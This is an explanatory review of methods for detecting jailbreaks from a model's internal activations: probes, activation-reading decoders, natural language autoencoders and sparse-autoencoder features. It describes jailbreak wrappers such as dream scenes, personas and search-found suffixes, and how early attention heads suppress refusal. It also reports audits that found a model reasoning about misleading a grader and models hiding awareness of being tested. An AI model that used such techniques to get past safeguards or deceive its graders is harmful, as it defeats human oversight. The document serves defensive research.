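# Detecting jailbreaks from a language model's activations: asking a decoder or reading features

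## What does it mean to detect a jailbreak from inside a model?

A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a safety-trained language model comply with a request it would normally refuse. For example, developers train chat models to refuse requests for instructions to build a bomb. But the model sometimes complies if the user presents the same request as a scene in a dream, a move in a storytelling game, or a task for a character who never refuses, or if the user adds a string of odd characters, found by a search algorithm, to the end. The wrapper is the framing or text that the user adds to the request.

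Many defences against jailbreaks check the text of the prompt or the answer. Researchers have also begun to examine the model's computation in between, and two of their approaches give results in words. In one, a second language model answers questions about the first model's internal state. In the other, software breaks that state into a list of labelled features, which a person or a classifier uses to detect jailbreaks.

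### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta often used in this research, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. Most activations of interest come from the residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. Part of what a layer adds comes from its attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The subject model is the model being inspected.

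The simplest detector is a linear probe. It multiplies each entry of an activation **a** by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

s = **w** · **a** + b

Training on labelled examples sets the weights, and the probe raises an alarm when the score s crosses a threshold. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) trained such a probe on 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. The weights define a direction in activation space. A cruder way to find such a direction is to take the difference between the average activations on many harmful prompts and on many harmless ones. A probe gives a score without an explanation, so it is the natural baseline for more elaborate methods.

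Activations may reveal something that the answer does not, because the answer shows only what the model did. Recognising that a request is harmful and refusing it could be separate computations, so a wrapper that disables refusal might leave the recognition in place. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) argues that the two are separate. *HARC* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge in certain layers (the late ones, in Llama-3.1-8B) and that this structure recurs across five model families. Asking the subject model is a poor substitute for reading its activations, since Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) note in *Predictive Concept Decoders* that a jailbroken Llama often fails to recognise what it did even when given its own transcript.

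### Four things a detector might detect

"Detecting a jailbreak" can mean any of the following:

- spotting a harmful request, wrapped or bare;
- spotting a jailbreak wrapper, whatever the request inside it;
- predicting that a jailbreak will succeed, so that the model is about to comply;
- finding the model's own representation of the harm, whether or not the model goes on to refuse.

A request for bomb-making instructions with no jailbreak wrapper is harmful, but the model will probably refuse it. A prompt can also use a well-known jailbreak template, such as a dream scene, to ask for something harmless, such as how to bake bread. Most real attacks fail. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) started with about 10,000 attack samples and kept only those where the model refused the bare request but complied with the wrapped one. That left 378 pairs for Llama-2-7B-Chat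 and 176 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A detector trained on all 10,000 samples would have learned mostly from failed attacks.

Papers often fail to distinguish these targets. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, describe their subject as jailbreak detection, but their positive examples come from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which are collections of harmful requests, and they don't study whether attacks succeed. Their Llama is the base version, which has no safety training to get around. At several layers, they read off the model's provisional guess about the next token and measure how uncertain it is. Their best signal on two of three models is the share of steps, from one token to the next, on which the uncertainty falls. About two-thirds of the way up the layers, this gave an average AUROC of 0.941 on Llama and on Qwen. (AUROC is the chance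 that a random positive example scores above a random harmless one; 0.5 is guessing.) When they used harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, AUROC fell to about 0.35 on both models, which means the harmless prompts usually scored *higher* than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal follows a prompt's structure and not its harmfulness.

### Does the harm signal survive a jailbreak?

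Yin and colleagues offer the most detailed evidence that it does. They began with the refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average activations at the end of harmful instructions and at the end of harmless ones. They then compared how much each attention head contributes to this direction on three sets of prompts: harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and the same harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks that succeeded.

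Of the 416 heads analysed in the first thirteen layers of Llama-3, 21 fell well below their level on the bare requests when attacks succeeded, and 17 rose above it. Another 80 hardly changed and still separated harmful from harmless prompts. The split was similar in Llama-2. The suppressed heads cluster in the first four layers and the strengthened ones in layers 5 to 12. Interventions on the heads suggest that suppressing the early group is enough to get past refusal.

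The signal seems to be weakened but still present in successful attacks. In the middle layers, the average size of the heads' contributions dropped from 0.397 on bare harmful requests to 0.222 on successful attacks in Llama-2 (a 44% loss), and from 0.0086 to 0.0062 in Llama-3 (28%). The measure takes absolute values, so a head that pushes against refusal counts as much as one that pushes towards it.

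Yin and colleagues also divided each head's response between the tokens of the harmful request and the tokens of the wrapper. Suppressed and strengthened heads responded almost alike to the request, but their median contributions from the wrapper were about −1.5 and +1.5 in standardised units, respectively. Much of the strengthened heads' strength therefore comes from the wrapper. Yin and colleagues take this as a reason why the harm signal persists, but the same pattern would appear if some of these heads were responding to text that looks like an attack rather than to harm.

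One practical detector adds up the most informative activations and needs no training. It was compared with using the model's own refusals as the detector. Both were scored by macro-F1, which averages, over the harmful and harmless classes, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms; 1 is perfect. On SALAD-Bench, a set of adversarial prompts, Gemma-2B's refusals scored 0.270 and its activations scored 0.976. For Llama-2-7B, the score on the same set rose only from 0.581 to 0.649, and on the adversarial part of HarmBench the activations did slightly worse than the refusals. All these test sets were half harmful and half harmless.

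In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) computed a harmfulness direction from pairs of harmful and harmless questions. Using 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful prompts, they then measured how closely the activations on successful jailbreaks aligned with that direction at the end of the instruction. In most of their models, alignment was clearly lower than for the same kind of request without a jailbreak, though the drop was much smaller in MPT 7B. But a larger drop did not mean that a jailbreak succeeded more often. Asking for a poem was among the jailbreaks that lowered alignment most, yet on Vicuna 13B it worked for only 33% of requests, compared with 97% for a persona prompt known as AIM. Measuring how strongly a model represents harm is therefore not a reliable way to predict whether it will comply.

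The two studies conflict less than their main findings suggest, because a signal can shrink considerably and still be readable. Neither study separates harm from refusal. Yin and colleagues use the refusal direction itself, and Ball and colleagues validate their harmfulness direction by showing that it makes a model refuse harmless questions. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* does separate them, and finds that the effect on these signals depends on the attack. Several methods weaken the refusal signal, but in some cases the model still represents the request as harmful. Persuasion, where the user argues for the request, can sometimes flip the harmfulness signal itself. A detector that relies on the model's representation of harm would have little signal to use in those cases.

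In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) found that jailbreak and benign prompts can be reliably told apart from a model's early layers onwards. They compressed each layer's activations to 20 numbers per prompt and trained a small classifier on each layer separately, in eight models. These included base models, which had not been trained to refuse, and one model whose safety training had been removed. In such models, the separation can hardly come from a safety mechanism under attack. More likely, the network represents the wrapper as a kind of text. The attacks were mostly personas, role-play and explicit orders to ignore the rules, and none used wrappers found by automated search. Kadali and Papalexakis also warn that high separation at a layer does not show that the layer causes the jailbreak.

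Which layers to examine is less settled. Nikolenko and colleagues find their signal strongest in the middle of the network and weaker at the last layer, though for one of their trend measures the drop in AUROC was large only on Gemma (from 0.796 to 0.458) and negligible on Qwen (from 0.752 to 0.743). *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) argues that the most informative layers vary between models, and even between prompts within one model. A detector that reads a single layer fixed in advance may therefore miss the signal.

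### Two ways of reading the same activations

Suppose a user asks a model to narrate a dream in which a character explains how to build a bomb. Software records the model's activations on this prompt before the model answers.

In the first method, an operator gives the activations to a decoder, a language model trained for LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about activations in natural language. If the operator asks, "What is the assistant thinking about right now?", the decoder might output, "The assistant is about to describe how to make an explosive device."

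The second route feeds the activations into a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. The operator gets a list of labels for those entries: "explosives", "violence", "dreams and sleep", "step-by-step instructions". The reply and the full list are made up for illustration, but the question and the first two labels come from Huang and colleagues. Their system combines the two routes.

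Three properties matter in comparing such outputs. The first is directness, or how little interpretation an output needs. The decoder's sentence names the harmful action, so an operator can act on it directly. The list needs more interpretation. A question about quarry blasting would also activate "explosives", so a person or a program has to decide which combinations of features should raise an alarm.

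Traceability is whether one can follow an output back to parts that can be inspected. A list of features is more traceable than a decoder's sentence because each feature has a strength, a direction in activation space, and a set of texts that activate it most, while the sentence comes with nothing comparable.

A detector is reliable if its output is right, including on prompts unlike those used to build it. Reliability has to be measured for both routes, because the decoder may have picked up the word "bomb" from the prompt and generated a plausible answer from it, and the label "violence" may misdescribe what its feature responds to.

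### Hits, false alarms and base rates

Recall is the share of jailbreaks that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Both depend on the threshold, and lowering it never reduces either. AUROC summarises how well a detector ranks prompts across all thresholds, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but not very informative about performance at any one threshold.

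What an operator wants to know is a different quantity again: when the alarm goes off, how likely is it to be right? If a fraction π of all prompts are jailbreaks, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are right = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

When jailbreaks are rare, the share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends mostly on its false positive rate. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 prompts are jailbreaks, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 900 jailbreaks and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless prompts, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. Perfect recall would raise that to only 9%. At the original 90% recall, cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would leave 999 false alarms, and about 47% of alarms would be correct.

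This is why a high AUROC can mislead. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that read model internals, on four models and twelve families of jailbreak. One of the detectors, from the *Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* paper, had an AUROC of 0.942 on Llama-2 against a family of attacks that use suffixes found by automated search. With the threshold set to allow 5% false positives on real users' prompts, it caught 11.4% of those attacks. Lowering the threshold enough to raise the measured false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% would have caught all of them, because the missed attacks' scores were bunched just below the threshold.

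At a 1% false-positive rate, the best internal detector, a plain linear probe on Llama-3, averaged 41.6% recall over the twelve families. In the example above, that recall would give the operator 416 true alarms among roughly 10,400, so about 4% of the alarms would be real.

A published false positive rate also depends on the harmless prompts used to measure it. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on a curated set of instructions. When they then ran the detectors on real users' prompts, the linear probe flagged 12% to 20% of them, depending on the model. Their recall figures measure the share of attack prompts flagged, not the harm prevented. In a manual audit of 40 answers that HarmBench's labels marked as harmful, only 3 met a stricter test of giving someone usable help.

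## How does a decoder answer a question about activations?

A decoder's prompt contains activations from the subject model in place of words at some positions, followed by a question in plain text. This is difficult for an off-the-shelf model because it was not trained on such input.

Two early methods, Patchscopes and SelfIE, insert activations into a copy of the subject model without training it further, and rely on the copy's existing abilities to put them into words. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) call these methods brittle, because activations from a middle layer look unlike the word embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input) that the copy expects. They therefore trained the copy. A review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), agrees that fine-tuning addresses the mismatch, but lists how well the decoder's learning generalizes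 as an open problem.

### LatentQA

Training a decoder requires activations paired with questions and correct answers, but nobody can look at an activation and write down what it means. Pan and colleagues got around this by putting known information in the prompts. Each training prompt begins with an instruction, called the control ("Imagine you are a pirate"), followed by an ordinary user message, called the stimulus ("What color is the sky?"). The control gives the question "How will the assistant speak?" a known answer, "Like a pirate." Without it, the model would reply in its default style, and there would be little to ask about. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the controls, stimuli, replies and questions. The dataset had 16,732 examples, of which 8,703 concerned information supplied in the prompt, 4,670 concerned goals and 3,359 concerned personas.

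Pan and colleagues then run the subject model on the prompt and record its activations. If the decoder received activations from the whole prompt, it could learn to copy the word "pirate" from the activation at that word. They therefore mask the control in many examples, so that the decoder gets only the activations over the stimulus. Attention heads carry some information about the instruction forward into these activations, and the decoder has to use it to get "pirate" from the activations on "What color is the sky?". Other examples leave the control visible or include the reply, which prepares the decoder for different kinds of input.

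The recorded activations come from layer 15 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The decoder starts as a copy of the same model, and the recorded activations are "patched" into its layer 0, meaning they replace the decoder's own activations at the placeholder positions. Pan and colleagues chose these two layers after trying many combinations. They explain the result by saying that middle layers hold the richest meaning and that entering at the bottom leaves the decoder the most layers to process it.

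Fine-tuning then adjusts the decoder to maximise

log p(answer | activations, question)

over the training set. The subject model stays as it was. In use, an operator supplies new activations and a new question, and the decoder outputs the most probable token at each step.

The labels describe what the control asked for, which may not be what Llama's activations represent. Pan and colleagues had o1-preview write the replies because Llama did not always follow the control. The abstract of the 2026 version, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, calls the data in *LatentQA* "pseudo-labeled", and the original paper warns that training without ground truth could teach the decoder to hallucinate.

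The first results, from December 2024, were strong. In one test, the decoder received the activations on a phrase like "players such as LeBron James" and had to name his sport. Over six kinds of fact, it averaged about 70% accuracy, against 38% for linear probes and 32% for Patchscopes, although the probes did better on one of the six (an athlete's position). The other test is closer to jailbreak detection because the decoder had to predict how a model would behave. The assistant had a hidden instruction to play a famous person, and the decoder received only the activations from the user's message. On a set of 25 scientists, it led to the right name 18.7 percentage points more often than prompting GPT-4, which had the full conversation, including the assistant's replies. On an easier set of mixed celebrities and characters, the lead was 2.7 points.

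Pan and colleagues also used the decoder to steer Llama, by computing how to change its weights so that a chosen answer would become true. When they steered Llama towards being a rogue biologist, hacker or chemist, it gave harmful content in response to all 30 harmful requests and 26 of 30 harmless ones. This is some evidence that the decoder has learned to detect something that drives Llama's behaviour. It also means that a tool for detecting jailbreaks can be used to make a model produce harmful content, as a jailbreak would.

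### Activation oracles

For about a year, later decoders mostly kept to single subjects, such as what a model has inferred about its user. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted a decoder that could take any question. The biggest change they made was to the training data, about a million examples of three kinds:

- the LatentQA questions about hidden instructions;
- seven existing classification datasets, reworded as yes/no questions such as "Is this statement true?";
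- a prediction task, in which the oracle gets activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and has to output up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after them.

The prediction task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. To check that the gain did not come only from more data, Karvonen and colleagues compared two mixtures of 400,000 examples each on Qwen3-8B. The mixture with 60% prediction examples did better on most measures, even though it contained fewer actual questions. The full mixture of one million examples did better still.

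Activations also enter the oracle differently. Its prompt states which layer they came from, then has one placeholder token per activation, then the question. If **v** is an activation from the subject model and **h** is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, the oracle continues from layer 1 with

**h′** = **h** + ‖**h**‖ · **v** / ‖**v**‖

Rescaling the subject model's activation to the length of **h** preserves only its direction. This puts activations from different layers on one scale, so the same oracle can take activations from a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the subject model, either singly or in a long sequence. Karvonen and colleagues add **v** to **h** because overwriting **h**, as LatentQA does, made activations grow excessively during training.

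The main tests were unlike anything in the oracle's training data. One used 20 copies of a model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The word appears nowhere in the prompt, so the oracle has to find it in the activations. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, a model followed hidden instructions written in an encoded form, and the oracle identified them in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best interpretability baseline. It also beat the interpretability baselines at revealing which gender a model had learned to assume for its user. On two of these three tasks, it beat the best method that only prompts the model and reads its replies. A fourth task was to identify the kind of bad advice a model had been fine-tuned on, and the oracle did about as well as an existing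 technique that needs tuning for each case.

Such results show that an oracle can generalise, but not that its individual answers can be trusted, since it was wrong about the secret word four times out of five. On facts about invented people that a model had learned in fine-tuning, oracles built on open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy, and one built on Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues list the lack of calibration as an important limitation, because the oracle isn't trained to express doubt and often answers even when its confidence is low. A jailbreak also differs from a secret word in that the harmful request is usually in the prompt, so an oracle could answer correctly through text inversion, which means restating nearby text.

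Since then, researchers have mostly worked on the training data and the layers the decoder reads. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, argue that many of the LatentQA questions can't easily be answered from the activations, so training on them rewards vague answers and guesses. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the subject model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that can't be answered from the text of the first. They also fed the oracle five neighbouring layers at once. The score on their benchmark, where 0 is chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435, and the new questions gave the largest single gain. They still describe the improvement in capability as marginal, but they consider the gain in ease of use substantial because answers became more specific and contained fewer made-up details.

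*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a newer method that patches activations from every layer of the subject model into the matching layer of the oracle. LatentQA instead patches activations from layer 15 into layer 0. A fifth of the newer method's training data trains the oracle to predict the subject model's response, which is closer to what a jailbreak monitor needs than the older training mixtures are. Predictive concept decoders restrict the decoder to a short list of active features.

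### Natural language autoencoders

All of these decoders depend on someone having questions with known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does without them. Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced the method in May 2026. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe it, an NLA consists of two models that both start as copies of the subject model. The verbalizer takes one activation **h** and writes a description z of it, a few short paragraphs long. The reconstructor gets only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average squared error

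L = E ‖**h** − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The idea is that a description has to contain much of the information in an activation if another model is to rebuild the activation from it.

The reconstructor learns to predict activations from descriptions by ordinary regression. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning. It samples several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to a better reconstruction more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure progress by the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

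L doesn't require the text to be readable or even true, so the two models could in principle end up using a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from where it started. Some early runs without the summaries ended in garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. With the summaries, paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly hurt the reconstruction, which suggests that it depends mostly on the meaning of the words.

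A description can identify an activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a closely related system by Chalnev, whose explanations could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes on the same activations still classified them better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide some more direct evidence in favour of NLAs. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit to a mouse in the NLA's description, rebuilt the activation from the edited text, and pushed the model in the direction of the difference. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time.

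The verbalizer's prompt is always the same and contains no question. One reason is that auditors often don't know what to ask. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions kept referring to the user as a Russian speaker well before the reply began. It is hard to think of a question that would have revealed this. The other reason is that a question gives the decoder a hint. If an operator asks an oracle whether the model takes the user to be Russian, "yes" is a plausible guess whatever the activation contains, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give unprompted statements more weight as evidence.

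The operator of a jailbreak monitor can't ask the NLA about a jailbreak, and the NLA may instead describe the dream, the characters and the grammar of the last sentence. Fine-tuning a verbalizer on the LatentQA questions can turn it into an oracle. In Anthropic's tests, this worked better than fine-tuning Opus 4.6 directly, but a simpler and cheaper form of pretraining was often as good, and rewording a question could shift scores by 10%.

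Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-deployment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The auditors traced the Russian replies to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. In another case, Opus 4.6 ignored the output of a tool that the testers had rigged, and the NLA descriptions suggested it was relying on an answer it had worked out earlier. A separate feature-based method supported this. With Mythos Preview, the descriptions suggested that the model was reasoning about how to mislead a grader without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat an NLA as a source of hypotheses to check by other means, because its descriptions often contain false details. They trust a theme that recurs over several tokens more than any single claim.

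Others have since trained NLAs on open models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) follows the same recipe on Qwen3-8B, and *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA still works, with little loss in reconstruction, on lightly fine-tuned versions of its subject model. A developer may therefore not need to train a new one after every small update. However, running an NLA takes a lot of compute because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

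### Turning an answer into an alarm

A monitoring system needs a number or a yes/no decision rather than a paragraph. Each way of getting one from a decoder loses some of the directness that makes decoders attractive.

The most obvious way is to have another language model grade the text. In the dream example, the grader would read the decoder's sentence about an explosive device and decide whether it names a harmful action. The operator keeps a readable explanation, but the decision now depends on the grader's interpretation as well as the decoder's. Vague answers are harder to grade. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) cites an earlier test by Jakkli and colleagues in which about half of an oracle's free-text answers were too generic to check.

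Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic, for example, used a grader to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. They picked 50 random tokens from each response, generated an NLA description for each token, and flagged the transcript if the grader found evaluation awareness in any of the 50 descriptions. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the grader agreed with them 97% of the time. The method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested.

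An any-of-50 rule is unforgiving about false alarms. If the grader wrongly flags a share e of harmless descriptions, and its errors are independent, the share of harmless transcripts that it flags is

1 − (1 − e)⁵⁰

With e at 1%, this comes to about 40%. The rule can also miss things. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, yet the NLA measure was lower than a simple count of such statements, apparently because the 50 tokens used, out of several thousand, seldom included the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend the measure only for comparing conditions. At 500 tokens per description, the measure also requires generating about 25,000 tokens per transcript.

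Asking a yes-or-no question without generating a text answer takes less compute. Before a language model outputs a token, it assigns every possible token a raw score, called a logit. The operator can use the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits as the alarm score and set a threshold on it, as with a probe. This works better than using the oracle's literal answer. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen models tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle's literal answers were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while the difference in logits gave an AUROC of 0.83.

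The order of the options can also bias the answer. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, therefore asked their question both ways round. They had trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer whenever it recognised a test, which gave them a label for every prompt. They then gave an oracle activations from before the sign appeared and asked, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" Suppose the true difference between the two logits is d, and the oracle adds a bias b to whichever option comes first. The two orders then give

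s₁ = d + b and s₂ = d − b

and their average is d. A bias that is the same for every prompt would not change the AUROC, since it leaves the ranking intact. It would matter for a fixed threshold, and averaging also helps if the bias varies from prompt to prompt.

Donnelly and colleagues compared 18 combinations of depth, wording and order, and the best one used a single order, with deployment named first, rather than the averaged score. Its median AUROC over four benchmarks was 0.632. An untrained copy of the model reached 0.580 when they picked its best combination in the same way, so the oracle's training added little. Both figures are probably too high, because they come from the same benchmarks used to pick the combinations. The best linear probe scored 0.661, only slightly higher than the oracle.

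Asking a closed question is less direct than grading the decoder's answer to an open one, because the operator gets a number and doesn't learn *what* the harmful action is. Someone also has to choose the question in advance, and its wording determines what is being detected. Asking "Is the user asking for something harmful?" targets harmful requests, while asking "Is the assistant about to comply with a harmful request?" targets attacks that will succeed.

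Two other methods keep some of the content. One is to ask the same open question many times and measure how often the answers agree. Torrielli and colleagues tested this on the secret-word task with four oracles, and with twenty samples, the share of agreeing answers was the best-calibrated confidence measure available for free text. Bauer and colleagues used agreement as a filter. In their test, an oracle named the secret word 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of the cases. The filter discarded about three-fifths of the correct answers, a heavy loss for a detector meant to catch attacks.

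Alternatively, a monitor can list the possible answers beforehand and have the oracle score each one. On the secret-word task, this was more accurate than free text for all four oracles, more than doubling accuracy in the best case, and its confidence best separated right answers from wrong ones. Torrielli and colleagues explain that in free text, generic words such as "secret" take probability away from the word itself. A jailbreak monitor could score a list of harm categories, such as explosives or malware, and report a category with its score, but it could not name a harm missing from the list.

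Asking the oracle how confident it is does not reliably show whether its answer is right. In one pair of samples from Torrielli and colleagues, where the secret word was "blue", its stated confidence was 100% for both a right and a wrong answer. Confidence measured by agreement over twenty samples was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

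## How are activations mapped onto features, and features onto an alarm?

A decoder turns activations into words in a single step that is hard to inspect. The feature-based method uses three steps. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation as a short list of features, a person or a language model works out what those features respond to, and a rule or classifier uses their strengths to decide whether to raise an alarm.

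### The sparse autoencoder

A single entry of an activation rarely means much. A model seems to represent many more concepts than an activation has entries, and it can do this by spreading each concept over many entries and letting the concepts overlap. An SAE is meant to separate the concepts by mapping the activation to a much longer vector in which only a few entries are nonzero.

It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation **h** into a list of feature strengths **z**, and the decoder (a single layer of weights, unlike the language-model decoders of LatentQA) tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

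**z** = σ(W_enc **h** + **b**_enc)

**ĥ** = W_dec **z** + **b**_dec

Each row of W_enc computes a raw score for one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction in activation space. The function σ sets most of the scores to zero. The simplest version, ReLU, zeroes negative scores. JumpReLU zeroes every score below a learned threshold, and TopK keeps only the k largest.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi et al., 2026) uses public SAEs for four chat models. The SAE for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct maps the 4,096 activation values at layer 17 onto about 131,000 features, 32 times as many. In the SAE for Gemma-2-2B, about 73 of 65,000 features are active on an average token.

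Training adjusts the weights and biases to keep the reconstruction close and the list short. A common loss is

L = ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ‖**z**‖₁

where ‖**z**‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths and λ sets how much the SAE pays for using them. TopK can do without the second term because k already fixes the length of the list. The loss contains no labels, so the SAE finds whatever directions help it rebuild activations cheaply, and nothing guarantees that "harmful request" is among them.

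As a toy example of the trade-off, suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary has four features. The encoder weights equal the feature directions, the biases are zero and the threshold is 1. On the word "bomb" in a prompt about a dream, the activation is (3, 0.4).

| Feature | Direction | Raw score | Strength after the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| explosives | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| dreams | (0, 1) | 0.4 | 0 |
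| cooking | (−1, 0) | −3 | 0 |
| tax law | (0, −1) | −0.4 | 0 |

The decoder outputs 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0), which differs from the original by 0.4 in one entry. With λ = 0.5, the loss is 0.16 + 1.5 = 1.66. Keeping the weak "dreams" signal at 0.4 would make the reconstruction perfect but raise the loss to 0.5 × 3.4 = 1.70.

For a jailbreak detector, this saving can be expensive. Yin and colleagues found that the harm signal is still present in successful attacks but weaker. A weakened signal could fall below a feature's threshold and vanish from **z**, while a linear probe on **h** could still use it. This may be part of the reason why classifiers on SAE features scored below probes on raw activations in all four models tested in *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*

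### A label is a hypothesis

An SAE's features have numbers but no labels. To label a feature, software runs a large body of text through the subject model and collects the passages that activate the feature most strongly. A language model then writes a short description of what those passages have in common.

Different language models can label the same feature differently. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists two labels for feature 2075 in an early layer of GPT-2 Small. GPT-3.5 Turbo described it as mentions of the term "Guardian", and GPT-4o mini described it as the word "guard" and its variations. Someone reading only the first label might think the feature was about a newspaper. The website's examples for this feature come from 24,576 short passages of web text, so neither label is based on how the feature behaves on jailbreaks.

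A feature's label is best treated as a prediction that the feature will be active on texts about X and inactive on others. The feature may turn out to be inactive on some texts about X, or active on texts about something else. For example, the passages that activate a feature most strongly may all be about explosives, while passages about fireworks, sport or loud music activate it more weakly. A feature can also respond to several unrelated things. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (2025) describes incomplete isolation of features as a limitation of SAEs, and proposes a score for how well each feature corresponds to a single concept.

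The obvious way to test a feature's label is to run the feature on new texts, including harmless ones on the same subject. Another is to strengthen the feature artificially and watch what the model does. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Gemma-2-2B normally answered a request about a wet-lab experiment, and the request activated a feature labelled "infectious disease". Strengthening that feature made the model give a refusal about infectious disease. This is good evidence that the feature's *effect* matches its label. But the feature could still be active on a harmless question about vaccines, so this test provides little evidence about false alarms.

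Another option is to reserve features for chosen concepts during training, which avoids having to label them afterwards. *Resilient Multi-Concept Steering in LLMs via Enhanced Sparse "Conditioned" Autoencoders* does this for attributes such as toxicity and style. The basic method adds a loss term that rewards a chosen feature for being active on examples of the concept and inactive elsewhere. This makes the feature's meaning less of a guess, but it requires labelled examples, which an SAE otherwise doesn't need, and makes the feature more like a probe.

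### From feature strengths to a verdict

The SAE gives one list per token, whereas an operator usually wants one decision per prompt. Getting there takes three choices.

**How to pool over tokens.** Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens, and the "explosives" feature has an activation of 3 on the word "bomb" and 0 everywhere else. Its average is 0.15. If the user adds a 180-token story around the request, the average drops to 0.015, although the request hasn't changed. The maximum stays at 3. But longer prompts have more tokens where a stray activation can occur, so using the maximum tends to raise more false alarms on long harmless prompts. A monitor can also skip pooling and check each token as it arrives. *NExT-Guard* (2026) does this so it can raise an alarm partway through a text.

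**Which features to use.** An operator can search the labels for words like "weapon" or "crime", which is quick and easy to explain but inherits every error in the labels. A statistical contrast avoids the labels. *NExT-Guard* compares feature activity on safe and unsafe samples and tracks the features that differ. It needs no training of its own, because it takes ready-made SAEs from public base models. The third option is to train a classifier on the pooled strengths:

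s = Σ w_f z_f + b

This has the same form as a linear probe, but its inputs are features instead of the activation's raw entries. Training sets the weights w_f, and a feature with a large positive weight counts as evidence of a jailbreak regardless of its label.

As with a probe, the operator runs the detector on harmless prompts and picks an alarm threshold that gives a tolerable false positive rate. Some designs have a threshold for each feature as well as one for the whole prompt.

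Reading features is an indirect route because it depends on interpretation, which enters at different points depending on how the features are chosen. When an operator chooses features by label, a language model has already interpreted the passages that activate each feature, and the operator must then judge which labels are suspicious. With a contrast or a classifier, somebody must decide which examples count as unsafe, but nobody has to read a label until an operator asks why the alarm went off.

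### ConceptGuard

In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) built a guardrail from logical rules over features. Later that year they renamed it ConceptGuard and changed its decision method. They studied Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model.

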